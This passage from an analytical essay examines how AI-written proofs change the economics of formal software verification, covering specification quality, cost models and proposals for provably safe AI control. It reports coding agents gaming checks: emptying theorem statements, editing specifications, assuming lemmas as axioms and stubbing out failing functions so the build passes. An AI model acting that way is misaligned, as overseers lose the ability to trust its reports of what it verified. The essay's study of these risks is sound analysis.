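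The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the main theorem explains only part of it. The theorem covers files that the library's own compressor produced, whereas a fuzzer feeds the decompressor mostly garbage. The language is the program's main protection against garbage. Ordinary Lean code can't read past the end of an array, and the agent credited Lean's type system for the absence of the usual flaws. Any memory-safe language would provide much of that protection without a proof.

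The overflow and the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem both happened because Lean's mathematical definition of an operation differed from the machine code that carries it out. In lean-zip, the mismatch caused a crash but did not affect the logic. In the Fermat example, native_decide accepted the machine code's result as part of a proof, so the mismatch led to a false theorem.

### What carries over to software

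A kernel checks a theorem about prime numbers and a theorem about page tables in the same way, so the Fermat proof is good evidence that a machine can check a software proof of 13 million lines in hours. Such a proof would be about 65 times as long as the original seL4 proof.

It is harder to know what was proved about software than about mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, while Heiser counts 4,900 lines of specification for the seL4 kernel. Mathematicians also share their definitions. Thousands of people have used Mathlib's definition of the real numbers, and every theorem they proved tested it a little. A company's definition of a valid invoice may have one user, and the only theorems that test it may be the ones the company wants to prove.

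In software verification, the definitions remain part of the final theorem, unlike those used to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. CompCert's final theorem, for example, includes its mathematical description of C.

Once the kernel accepts a proof, mathematicians no longer need the computer, although they may spend years working out what the proof means. The number theorist James Maynard, quoted by TecnoAndroid, distinguishes establishing a theorem from explaining why it is true. Users of software care less about the explanation, but they have to run the program, so they also depend on the compiler, the runtime and the hardware. For example, a verified ZIP library can still crash on a 156-byte file.

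## Who writes the specification, and does that get cheaper too?

Suppose the specification of a sort function requires only that the result be in ascending order. A program that returns the empty list for every input meets this specification, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, and any proof assistant would accept the proof. Requiring the result to contain exactly the numbers that occur in the input rules that program out, but a program could still turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. To guarantee sorting, the specification must also require each number to appear as often in the result as in the input.

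Experts also miss gaps in specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two arrays. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated test showed that the empty list always satisfies it.

A proof is therefore only as useful as its specification. The human cost H in the cost model covers deciding what the system should do, stating it formally, and checking that the formal statement matches that decision.

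### Deciding what is wanted

Ordinary requests leave many details unspecified. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], which could mean [1, 2, 3, 4] or, if every repeated number is removed, [1, 3, 4]. A model that writes the code picks one reading, and the user may never notice there was a choice.

TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped build at Microsoft Research, uses the model to generate several programs from a request. It then looks for inputs on which the programs give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. If the user requests the shared elements of two lists, it may ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

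The study was small and used short, self-contained functions. TiCoder also produces no question for the user when all its candidate programs make the same wrong assumption, and the user has to know the answer to any question it does produce. Mike Dodds, who wrote the Galois article on missing specifications, says that when he asks clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour, they typically reply that they don't know because they haven't thought about that situation. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that the verifier check the answer while a person checks the question, and suspects that people can't outsource deciding what to ask.

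### Stating it formally

Models can do much of the translation into formal language, but published accuracy ranges from about 25% to 98%, depending heavily on what input the model receives and how researchers judge the result.

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models write Rocq specifications for 164 short Python functions. A specification passed if a model could prove that it accepted the function's correct outputs, on about 756 test inputs per function, and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong outputs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28%. Specifications written and cross-reviewed by experts passed the correct-output tests only 30% of the time, because the model doing the proofs couldn't finish them, so the 28% mostly reflects how well models could prove things in late 2025. A clearer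 weakness in Gemini's specifications is that 22% didn't compile.

The experts needed several person-weeks for their 164 specifications. If "several" means four, each specification took about an hour and covered a function of a few lines.

*VeriContest* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on a 300-problem version of its programming-contest benchmark. In one attempt, the model wrote correct code from the English description for 97% of the problems, an acceptable specification for 57%, and a proof for 15%. Specifications were therefore harder than code and easier than proofs, at least without retries. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could retry and were given the finished programs and their tests. Together they annotated 108 of 110 Dafny programs so that the programs verified, with an average of two attempts each.

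In practice, nobody knows beforehand that the program is correct. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the team that ported CompCert) gave three models an English requirement and a human-written C program for it, without saying whether the program was correct. They asked the models to write a specification in ACSL, a language for annotating C. If the program is wrong, verification should fail when the specification matches the requirement.

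GPT-5.5 wrote such a specification for only 26.0% of 903 wrong programs, and the much cheaper GPT-5.4-mini did so for 24.6%. The true rate for GPT-5.5 is probably higher, since 42% of its well-formed specifications were too complex for the team's automatic check to classify. The team had also switched off the models' reasoning mode, and scores in Yao's Lean experiments were much lower with reasoning off.

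The most dangerous outcome, a machine-checked proof that a buggy program is correct, was rarer. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 33 of the 903 wrong programs passed verification, and with GPT-5.4-mini's, 83 did. In 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 cases, the specification had copied the program's mistake, and in the other six it was too loose.

One of the team's examples shows how a specification can copy the code of a correct program. The requirement describes a figure that starts as a single cell at step one and at each later step gains every cell that touches its sides. It asks for the number of cells at step n, and the program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 received only the code, it specified that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1, which verified immediately but only restated the code. When it also received the requirement, it defined the figure step by step, as the requirement does. That specification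 is worth proving, but the solvers failed because the proof needs induction. Across 500 correct programs and three models, specifications written from the code alone verified more often (23%) than those written from both (18%), so counting verified programs favors specifications that prove less.

### Checking that the statement says it

A failed proof can reveal that a specification is false or requires too much. Spiwack tried writing only the specifications for a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true, and had an agent write the code and proofs. The main invariant took about 50 lines, and his first version was wrong. The agent couldn't prove it, but its counterexamples helped him find what he had left out. As in the CompCert port, failed proofs never reveal that a specification requires too little.

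Mutation testing looks for weak specifications. The tester makes a small change to a verified program, such as replacing < with ≤, and runs the verifier again. If the changed program still verifies, the specification may be too weak. *MutDafny* (Amaral and Mendes, 2025) did this to 794 real Dafny programs and examined some of the surviving changes by hand. It found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. Some changes survive only because they don't affect the output, so *DafnyCert* (2026) also looks for a valid input on which the changed program gives a different result. Such an input proves that the specification permits two behaviours, but a person still has to decide whether that matters. For instance, a route planner may be free to return any of several shortest routes.

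Another way to check a specification is to prove consequences that should follow from it. When Dafny verifies a call to a method, it uses only the method's specification, not its body, so an assertion that sorting [2, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 2] verifies only if the specification implies it. In *Automatic Generation*, such assertions consistently exposed weak specifications, even when the method itself had verified.

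Researchers also use independent review. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent formalises a set of eligibility rules, a second agent writes a program from the same text, and Dafny checks one against the other. If the second agent's program calls the first agent's definition, the proof succeeds without a second reading of the rules, so the researchers search for such calls and discard those results. Two agents can still misread the rules in the same way, especially if they run on similar models. Comparing a specification with a trusted reference is also fallible, because the audit in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found defects in the references too.

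One review is also not enough while agents keep editing. Spiwack's agent changed his specifications, assumed lemmas as axioms and once duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a rewrite was correct. He recommends keeping the important statements in a separate place, where any change is easy to see. The 1,091 emptied statements in the CompCert port show how many changes can otherwise go unnoticed.

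Most of these accuracy figures come from very small programs. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that the programs in two of the usual Dafny benchmarks average 19 lines.

### Djinnlang

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much people would have to read if AI wrote everything except the specification. It describes a language in which the programmer writes only constraints. A conventional translator turns these into Dafny proof obligations, which the agent can't alter. The agent writes the code and the proofs, and Dafny checks them.

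Every function's specification must determine its output. Write pre(x) for the conditions on the input x, and q(x, o) for the constraints that connect it to an output o. The agent has to prove both of these:

- **Unambiguity:** if pre(x), q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) all hold, then o₁ = o₂.
- **Existence:** if pre(x) holds, some o satisfies q(x, o).

A specification can be checked by proving that exactly one answer satisfies it. The two-line specification of the largest number in a list passes this check. "The result is in ascending order" fails because both [] and [1, 2] satisfy it. If two constraints contradict each other, the proof that an answer exists fails. Henniger and colleagues therefore encourage programmers to include redundant constraints. For example, someone specifying a function that converts numbers to text might type 100 instead of 10 when extracting a digit. A redundant line saying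 that every character is at most "9" exposes the mistake by contradicting it.

The rule catches incomplete specifications but not wrong ones. For example, "the result is the empty list" fully determines the output of a sort function, but that output is wrong for any non-empty input. The rule also forces decisions that may not matter to anyone. A Sudoku grid with few clues can have many solutions, so the Sudoku specification requires the one that comes first in dictionary order.

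Henniger and colleagues had two agents implement three programs: the Sudoku solver, an LZ77 file compressor, and an interpreter for a small programming language. GPT-6 Astra also implemented Djinnlang's translator from a Djinnlang specification. The table counts lines in the first version that passed.

| Program | Specification | Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | Proof, Claude Fable 5.1 | Code, GPT-6 Astra | Proof, GPT-6 Astra |
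| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudoku | 70 | 303 | 929 | 76 | 348 |
| LZ77 | 81 | 448 | 2,339 | 72 | 206 |
| Interpreter | 166 | 257 | 655 | 187 | 395 |
| Translator | 4,088 | – | – | 4,715 | 31,823 |

Nobody has to read the proofs, so the specification's length should be compared with the code's. Astra's code is hardly longer than the specification, and for LZ77 it is shorter, so someone who reads the specification instead of Astra's plain program has almost as much to read. The specification is much shorter than code written to run fast. After a round of optimisation, Claude's interpreter had 1,440 lines, while the specification still had 166.

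The translator is the only one of the four of a realistic size. Its specification and code are each about 25 times as long as the interpreter's, so the specification didn't shrink relative to the code. Henniger and colleagues made no effort to keep the specification short, and much of it deals with error messages and input and output, but any specification that has to define every error message gets longer as the number of messages grows.

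In the same comparison, Astra's work on the translator would have cost an estimated $1,950 at list price, against $3 to $9 for the first version of each small program. Cost therefore grew as code size raised to a power, the size exponent, of between 1.3 and 2.0, depending on which small program is the baseline. These are different kinds of program, so the range is only suggestive.

The three small programs, including optimisation, cost about $47 and took 33 minutes with Astra, compared with about $1,026 and 21 hours with Claude. The first accepted versions cost about $16 with Astra and $360 with Claude. Both agents ran on flat-rate subscriptions, so these costs are estimates from list prices. Most of Claude's estimate is a charge for storing text in the cache, and Astra's logs don't record that charge.

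The cheaper programs were far slower. On hard Sudoku puzzles, Claude's optimised solver took 0.13 seconds and Astra's took 48 seconds. Astra's first compressor crashed on all three large test files because it ran out of stack memory, although its proof was valid. The specification determined every output but did not cover memory or time.

Henniger and colleagues report only line counts, not the hours people spent, which matter most for H. Language models drafted the three small specifications, and the team "checked them carefully". The tools helped with the checking. While the team was drafting the translator's specification, four obligations turned out to be unprovable, and each revealed a real mistake.

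### Short and reusable

Two observations support the view that writing specifications will continue to take little effort. Specifications are often shorter than code, and in four of the six systems Heiser compared, they were about half as long. They are also reusable. LARK's team reviews its formal description of each GPU language once, and every later proof about a program in that language relies on it. Lahiri says a single class invariant, a property that holds for a whole module, can replace hundreds of specifications of individual functions.

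Only reuse makes H grow slowly, though, because a specification that stays half as long as the code still grows in proportion to it.

Reuse can save much of the work of writing specifications when people have already agreed on a standard. 3DGen, another system from Lahiri's group, used agents to translate the written standards for 20 network formats into a specialised specification language. A verified tool then generates the program that reads each format from its specification, so there is no separate code to review. Anyone who handles the same format can use the same specification.

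### Too many specifications

Dodds replies that such cases are "a tiny and very unrepresentative niche". He says useful formal specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about, with a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings. Users and designers tend to agree on them, and they tend to change little when the system does. The kinds of software that people have verified successfully have specifications like these.

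Most other systems have too many specifications, which are incomplete and contradict each other. A client asked for a specification may send two slides or a 7,000-page requirements document. When the system and the document disagree, the client says that the difference doesn't matter or that they changed that part six months ago.

Dodds's best evidence is the PDF format, which is hard to specify even though it has a maintained standard and countless implementations. Users blame the PDF reader when a document won't open, so every reader repairs malformed documents, each slightly differently. His team could not say whether most of the PDFs in a large collection were valid. Galois worked for several years on a formal specification in a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, but Dodds concedes that it neither matches what real PDF readers do nor settles what they should do. A better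 prover would not have helped, because there was no agreed behaviour to specify.

PDF is probably an extreme case, because no single organisation controls the documents. A company can decide what its own software should do, but it rarely has a reason to decide everything, which Djinnlang's rule would require.

### Four cases

The CompCert compiler's specification saved little reading at first, since its language definitions had about 4,200 lines and its algorithms about 5,900. It saved more later, because the three optimisations that GPT-6 Astra added to the Lean version needed no new specification. At 200 lines an hour, a plausible pace for careful reading, the definitions take 21 hours to read, which costs about $1,800 at seL4's rate of pay, however many optimisations the compiler gains. This case supports the optimists almost completely.

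For a file compressor, the theorem that decompression undoes compression fits on one line, but a program that returns every file unchanged also satisfies it. Djinnlang's LZ77 specification rules this out by defining the fewest pieces into which the format can divide a file and requiring the compressor to achieve that number. This takes 81 lines, which stayed the same while Claude's code grew from 448 lines to 545. Writing the specification takes little work here as well, provided that someone notices that the one-line theorem isn't enough.

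In August 2023 the computer that processes flight plans for British air traffic control shut down because of a single valid plan. It had to extract the part of the route that crossed British airspace, but the route contained two waypoints that were far apart and had the same name, and it matched the wrong one.

Suppose a programmer repairs this function in Lean. The specification needs only a few lines: the result is an unbroken stretch of the filed route, it begins where the route enters British airspace and ends where it leaves, and every valid plan that crosses Britain has such a stretch. The difficulty is defining "valid", which requires knowing how pilots and airlines actually name places. If the programmer assumes that no two waypoints in a plan share a name, a proof can succeed for code that still fails on the plan from 2023. Mutation tests wouldn't expose that assumption, and neither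 would a second agent working from the same document. Djinnlang's rule would instead make the programmer decide what to return for a route that crosses Britain twice.

A commercial web application of 100,000 lines would need about 87,000 lines of specification if it needed as much per line as Djinnlang's translator. At the same reading speed, checking the specification once would take some 435 hours and cost about $38,000, nearly twice what the agents' 100,000-line C compiler cost to write. The estimate also assumes that somebody already knows what every screen should do. In Spiwack's tiny project, the SAT solver had a simple specification, but the command line and the code that reads input files didn't really have one. He thinks he would have finished sooner by programming the whole thing by hand, without the proofs.

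Complete specification is therefore a poor goal for such software, but partial specification can work well. The rule "No customer can read another customer's invoices" takes a few lines to specify and applies to every page the company will ever add. Dodds gives a similar example, Rust's guarantee against memory errors, which is one short statement that holds for every program the language's checker accepts. For the invoice rule, someone still has to define what a customer is and what counts as reading. A proof of the rule also doesn't show that the invoices are correct. Metz points out in a *New York Times* article on AI verification companies that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

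Some firms now expect such limited guarantees to be worthwhile. Jane Street, a trading company, used to think that formal verification made no sense even for its most critical software. It is now building a formal-methods team because coding agents have changed the cost.

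## Is AI adding code and complexity faster than it lowers the cost of proof?

The coding agents that changed Jane Street's mind about formal verification also produce more code that people might want to verify. In the cost model, writing more programs of the same size doesn't change the ratio of proof cost to code cost, because ten small programs need ten times the proof work of one but also cost ten times as much to write. Verification falls behind if individual programs grow and the size exponent b is above 1, or if specification work grows with the code while the cost of writing code falls.

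### More code, slightly more software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that become part of the product) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind Stepwise) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. When the study compared developers only with colleagues in the same month, the estimated effect of AI fell to 1.46 times.

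The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. But many changed lines replace old ones, so the codebase grew more slowly than the activity, from about 4 million lines in 2024 to 6.5 million in 2026, or about a quarter a year. Over the same period, the company's repositories (separately stored projects) increased from about 500 to more than 1,000, so the average repository shrank from about 8,000 lines to under 6,500. The growth seems to have come from more programs rather than larger ones. A few core systems could still have grown a lot, and the study did not measure what the added code accomplishes.

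Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents wrote 17.3 times as many lines as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes), the often-quoted 180% rise. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

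These figures imply about 13 times as many lines written per release. If all those lines stayed in the programs, released software would be growing fast enough to make b very important. Many probably don't stay, because agents repeatedly rewrite their own code. The study counts lines written, not the size of the finished programs, and it leaves out most software that companies keep private.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between commits and releases to steps people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a one-stage version of their formula with equal weights on both, an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26% if the human work stayed the same.

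### What a line of code and a line of proof cost

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used up to 64 Claude agents at a time to translate its 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per original line. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, but outsiders can check some of his claims. He wrote that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, already ran on the Rust version, and Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number inside his own copy of Claude Code.

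The port was impressively fast, but it is weak evidence about complexity. The new program was supposed to behave exactly like the old one, and more than a million test assertions checked that it did. It now has about 780,000 lines, 46% more than the original, so a line count can rise by nearly half with almost no new behaviour to specify.

The cost of the Bun port can also be compared with that of the Lean port of CompCert. Compiler algorithms made up 14% of the lines in CompCert's first version. If that share still holds, the 149,038 ported lines contain about 21,000 lines of compiler, and each compiler line cost $2.90 to $4.10 to port with its proof, or 9 to 13 times as much as a line of Bun. The hand-made seL4 microkernel cost about ten times as much with its proof as its design and code alone. By this comparison, AI has made proof and code cheaper by about the same factor, and p/q in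 the model has not changed.

Sumner's own estimate of the savings suggests the opposite. He thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, which would cost about $470,000 at seL4's pay rates. By that estimate, AI made the code about three times cheaper. The Iris library estimate is that AI made proof-writing 15 to 140 times cheaper. If both are right, the cost of proof (p) has fallen by a factor 5 to 50 times larger than the cost of code (q) has.

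I put more weight on the second comparison for routine lemmas and on the first for whole systems. Neither is strong, but together they give a useful range. A line of Rocq does more than a line of Zig, which makes verified code look too expensive, and the CompCert agents had a finished proof to copy, which makes it look too cheap. At b = 2, a fivefold advantage for proof disappears once programs are five times larger. That takes about seven years if programs grow by a quarter a year, as that company's codebase did, and a little over two if they double every year.

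### How fast AI work gets cheaper

Published estimates of the fall in AI prices differ by a factor of hundreds, mainly because they hold different things fixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks the median list price of models on sale, regardless of capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, follows the price per token of models that reach a fixed benchmark score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplies that price by the number of tokens used, because newer models often write much more before they answer. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates the price of a given level of capability across the whole market, as statisticians do for computers.

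| Source | What it measures | Fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | Median price per token, early 2023 to early 2026 | About 4-fold |
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed benchmark score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score, 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Price of AI at a given level of performance | 13-fold |
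| Zhu | List price per token adjusted for capability, January 2025 to July 2026 | About 40% (1.7-fold) |

The fast estimates follow a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu's index averages over all the models that sellers list, including many that such a buyer would never choose. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. The first version, from August 2026, also reported a price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data were too uncertain to establish a fall or rule out a rise.

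The fast estimates fit proofs best when the task stays the same. A cheap model can now often prove a lemma that a frontier model proved last year, as in the RAIN tests. Even for such tasks, the fast estimates may be too high. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues also had only 21 data points for software engineering.

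Verifying new and larger systems requires the strongest models, and the cost of running those on benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the cost has risen because the tasks are longer. It estimates that, on the longest tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, frontier models cost about 3% of what a person would, and that this share has not risen. If the same is true of proofs, a big verification would cost more each year without becoming more expensive relative to human labour.

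Actual spending has gone up. At the company with the doubling target, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Some buyers pay far less than list price. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) describes 130,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics that cost about $100 in subscription fees, while metered usage reached $2,576 at list prices. If providers stop selling subscriptions this cheaply, proofs could get more expensive for a while even as models improve.

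### Putting the rates together

The table below shows how much a machine-written proof of one program would cost after a year, as a multiple of today's cost. The 25% growth rate is the company codebase's, and the other two are hypothetical. The price falls come from Zhu, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, and Epoch AI. The exponents are the ends of the range consistent with the evidence on proof effort.

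| Growth in program size | Exponent b | Prices fall 40% | Prices fall 5-fold | Prices fall 13-fold | Change in proof cost relative to code cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 | None |
| 25% | 2 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 1.25 times higher |
| Doubles | 1 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.15 | None |
| Doubles | 2 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 2 times higher |
| Tenfold | 1 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.77 | None |
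| Tenfold | 2 | 60 | 20 | 7.7 | 10 times higher |

If programs grow 25% a year, the proof gets cheaper in every column, whichever exponent is right. The exponent makes a large difference only if programs at least double in size every year. As in the cost model, the last column doesn't depend on the price of AI.

The total cost of a proof falls in most of the table, so verification could spread among owners who weigh that cost against the bugs a proof would prevent. Owners who think of verification as a surcharge on development could still conclude that it is as expensive as ever, because they care about the last column, which never improves.

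Cheaper AI lowers the cost of writing proofs, but it doesn't lower the cost of people reading the specification unless it also reduces how much they have to read. Suppose a line of code costs 20 cents, its proof costs ten times as much, and its share of the specification takes 38 cents of human reading, as in the earlier estimate for a commercial web application. Verification then costs $2.38 a line, and cheaper proofs can cut that only about sixfold, to 38 cents. Reading the specification would cost more than the proof after just over three years at Zhu's rate of price decline, one year if prices fall fivefold a year, or eight months at Epoch AI's rate.

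Under these assumptions, the verified share of new software should rise if one short specification, such as a rule that no customer can read another's invoices, covers a growing program. The share should stay roughly constant if specifications grow with the code but owners' losses from bugs grow just as fast. It should fall if every new feature needs its own specification and the number of people able to check specifications stays about the same. The amount of human work per line matters more than either the exponent or the rate at which AI prices fall, at least while programs grow as slowly as they did at that one company.

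The verified share of software also depends on which programs people count. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in three of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. The proportion of new applications with almost no users has risen. If most of the added software has almost no users, the verified share of all programs could fall while the verified share of the software people rely on rises.

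### Writing code that is easy to prove

Describing this as a race assumes that AI writes the kind of code people write today. Agents could also write programs in languages with stronger built-in checks, keep the parts separate, and simplify existing systems on request. This would lower b and k, and it takes developers less effort than it used to because they no longer have to work within the restrictions by hand.

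Bun's port from Zig to Rust is a large example. Many of Bun's crashes came from memory errors, such as using memory after the program had released it. In Zig, programmers had to remember to release memory wherever needed, and Sumner's alternative to a rewrite was a set of coding rules that people would have had to enforce. In safe Rust, the compiler rejects most of these errors. About 4% of the new code is still in blocks marked "unsafe", which turn off some of the checks, mostly so that the code can call older C and C++ libraries.

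The agents also split the program, which Zig compiled as one unit, into about 100 separately compiled parts with no circular dependencies. The split caused about 16,000 compiler errors, which 64 agents worked through. Anyone trying to prove something about the system would want smaller parts with one-way dependencies. Nobody has proved the Rust version correct, but developers could write specifications for selected parts and use Verus to check the code against them.

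A rewrite needs a good test of whether the behaviour stayed the same. Bun's test suite didn't depend on the programming language, but the port still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team fixed. At one point Sumner asked the agents to get every part to compile, and they replaced failing functions with empty placeholders. The agents on the CompCert port had similarly emptied theorem statements. Many companies have weaker tests than Bun and would find it harder to notice such problems.

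New code offers more opportunity for this approach. A study by He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from no effect. If AI writes mostly new code, developers can still choose a checkable language and a modular design for it.

### Why companies might not bother

Competition is a reason to expect that they won't. The company in that study measured its goal in merged pull requests, so a proof would not have counted toward it. As the number of pull requests tripled, the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but they couldn't keep up with the increase.

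Reviewing code takes less work than specifying it, and companies already skip review. The same is true in open source, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

Kleppmann hoped that the pressure would favour proof. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it, which would help a company whose reviewers are overloaded. But this company reduced human review without any proof and saw little harm. The share of changes it reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, but a manager who sees only them has no reason to slow down.

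Sumner rejected a rewrite by hand because it would have stopped bug fixes and new features for a year, but he went ahead when the interruption shrank to 11 days. This suggests that competition mostly rules out slow improvements, and that companies might accept verification too if agents could do it in days without delaying releases. Having to write and check thousands of lines of specification would still delay them.

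Performance is another obstacle. In the Djinnlang experiment, Astra's Sudoku solver had a shorter proof than Claude's but was far slower. Developers who compete on speed would need the longer proof or have to do without one. Bun didn't face this choice, because its Rust version ran 2% to 5% faster than the Zig one. Rust provides memory safety with almost no loss of speed, but proving what a program computes often requires slower code or a longer proof.

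### Who buys verified software

No one seems to have published a count of how much software is verified, but the share must be tiny. The six verified systems that Heiser compared total about 31,000 lines of code, while the mid-sized company above has 6.5 million. Research groups and public agencies such as DARPA have paid for much of the best-known work. The private buyers are mostly firms for which one error can be very expensive, such as Jane Street.

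Start-ups are betting that this market will grow. Metz names &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, and says Anthropic and OpenAI also hope to verify software with Lean. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded &Truth, argues that the methods behind the recent mathematical proofs will also work for software. The companies want to do in hours or days what takes experts years. Metz reports no measured results for software from any of them, and Axiom's main public result, the Stacks Project, is in mathematics. Their plans are evidence that investors and founders expect demand, but only weak evidence that customers will pay.

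Their case rests largely on hacking. AI systems can now find and exploit flaws quickly, so a bug that nobody would have found a few years ago can lead to a break-in. In Kleppmann's terms, this raises the expected cost of bugs while AI lowers the cost of proofs, and both changes favour verification. Software makers may also bear more of the cost of bugs if customers leave or sue after an attack.

Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The start-ups therefore can't yet point to a general rise in attacks on the public. This doesn't refute them, because three months is a short time and people may not know about attacks on the companies that hold their data.

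Cheaper attacks also raise demand for other defences, and AI makes those cheaper as well. Since the port, Bun's team has run 11 rounds of AI security review and tested its parsers continuously with malformed input. That testing had led to about 15 fixes after 100 billion runs. These methods don't prove that Bun is free of exploitable bugs, but they need no specification beyond "don't crash", and they work on the code as it is. A verification company has to offer something worth paying for beyond these defences. This will be easiest where testing can't reach every important case and the property is short enough to state, such as a rule about who may read which data.

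## Do cheaper proofs reach AI systems themselves?

Companies that buy verified software mostly want fewer bugs, but some AI safety researchers want to use machine-checked proofs to keep AI systems under control, even when those systems are more capable than the people using them. Their plan needs a great many proofs, so it looked hopeless when experts had to write each one by hand. The fall in the price of proofs since 2024 removes that obstacle, but the plan faces others.

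### Letting an untrusted AI write the proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful AI should run only as code that carries a proof that it meets requirements set by people. Secure hardware would check the proof and refuse to run anything without one. They divide the work into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge the system needs.
2. Write the specification.
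3. Write code that meets it.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

Machine learning already beat people at the first step in tasks such as translation. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the second, with AI helping them to be thorough. They considered the last two steps the hard ones and cited the seL4 microkernel as an example of how much effort those steps took people.

The argument depends on automating the proof step, because people can then leave the search for a proof to an AI they don't trust and rely only on the checker, which can be tiny. The checker for the proof system MetaMath has only 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro also expected AI to shorten the search by splitting proofs into parts. A proof made up of 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion candidates, but two separate halves of 20 choices have only about two million in total.

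*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this idea into a framework with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

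They concede that such guarantees require highly specialised labour even for simple properties of software, and they expect AI to do much of that work. To make this safe, they suggest an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and learns only mathematics and computer science. Such a system would know little about the outside world and have few ways to seek power in it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that proofs would be cheaper than tests in the long run. Developers have to repeat a thorough set of safety tests for every new system, which tempts them to cut corners. A good specification and verification method can serve many systems, so verifying each later system should cost much less. In the cost model, this reuse spreads H over several systems. Each new system still needs its own proof, and the cost of that proof depends on the system's size and how it is built.

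Evidence since 2024 supports the expectation about proof search more strongly than anything available at the time. Agents have re-proved the whole core of the Iris library and ported a verified compiler. The idea of an isolated prover has held up less well, because these are general coding agents that know about far more than mathematics. Their broader knowledge doesn't make their proofs less valid, but it matters when they help write the specification, which they could weaken by accident or on purpose.

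Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a system is unsafe if no proof of its safety exists. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property of it has no proof, there must be some way to violate the property, and a sufficiently powerful AI might find it. However, the theorem doesn't limit the proof's length. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, and a proof that went through them one at a time would be valid but too long to write down. A proof of practical length needs some regularity in the design that lets one argument cover many states.

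### Proofs about the world outside the computer

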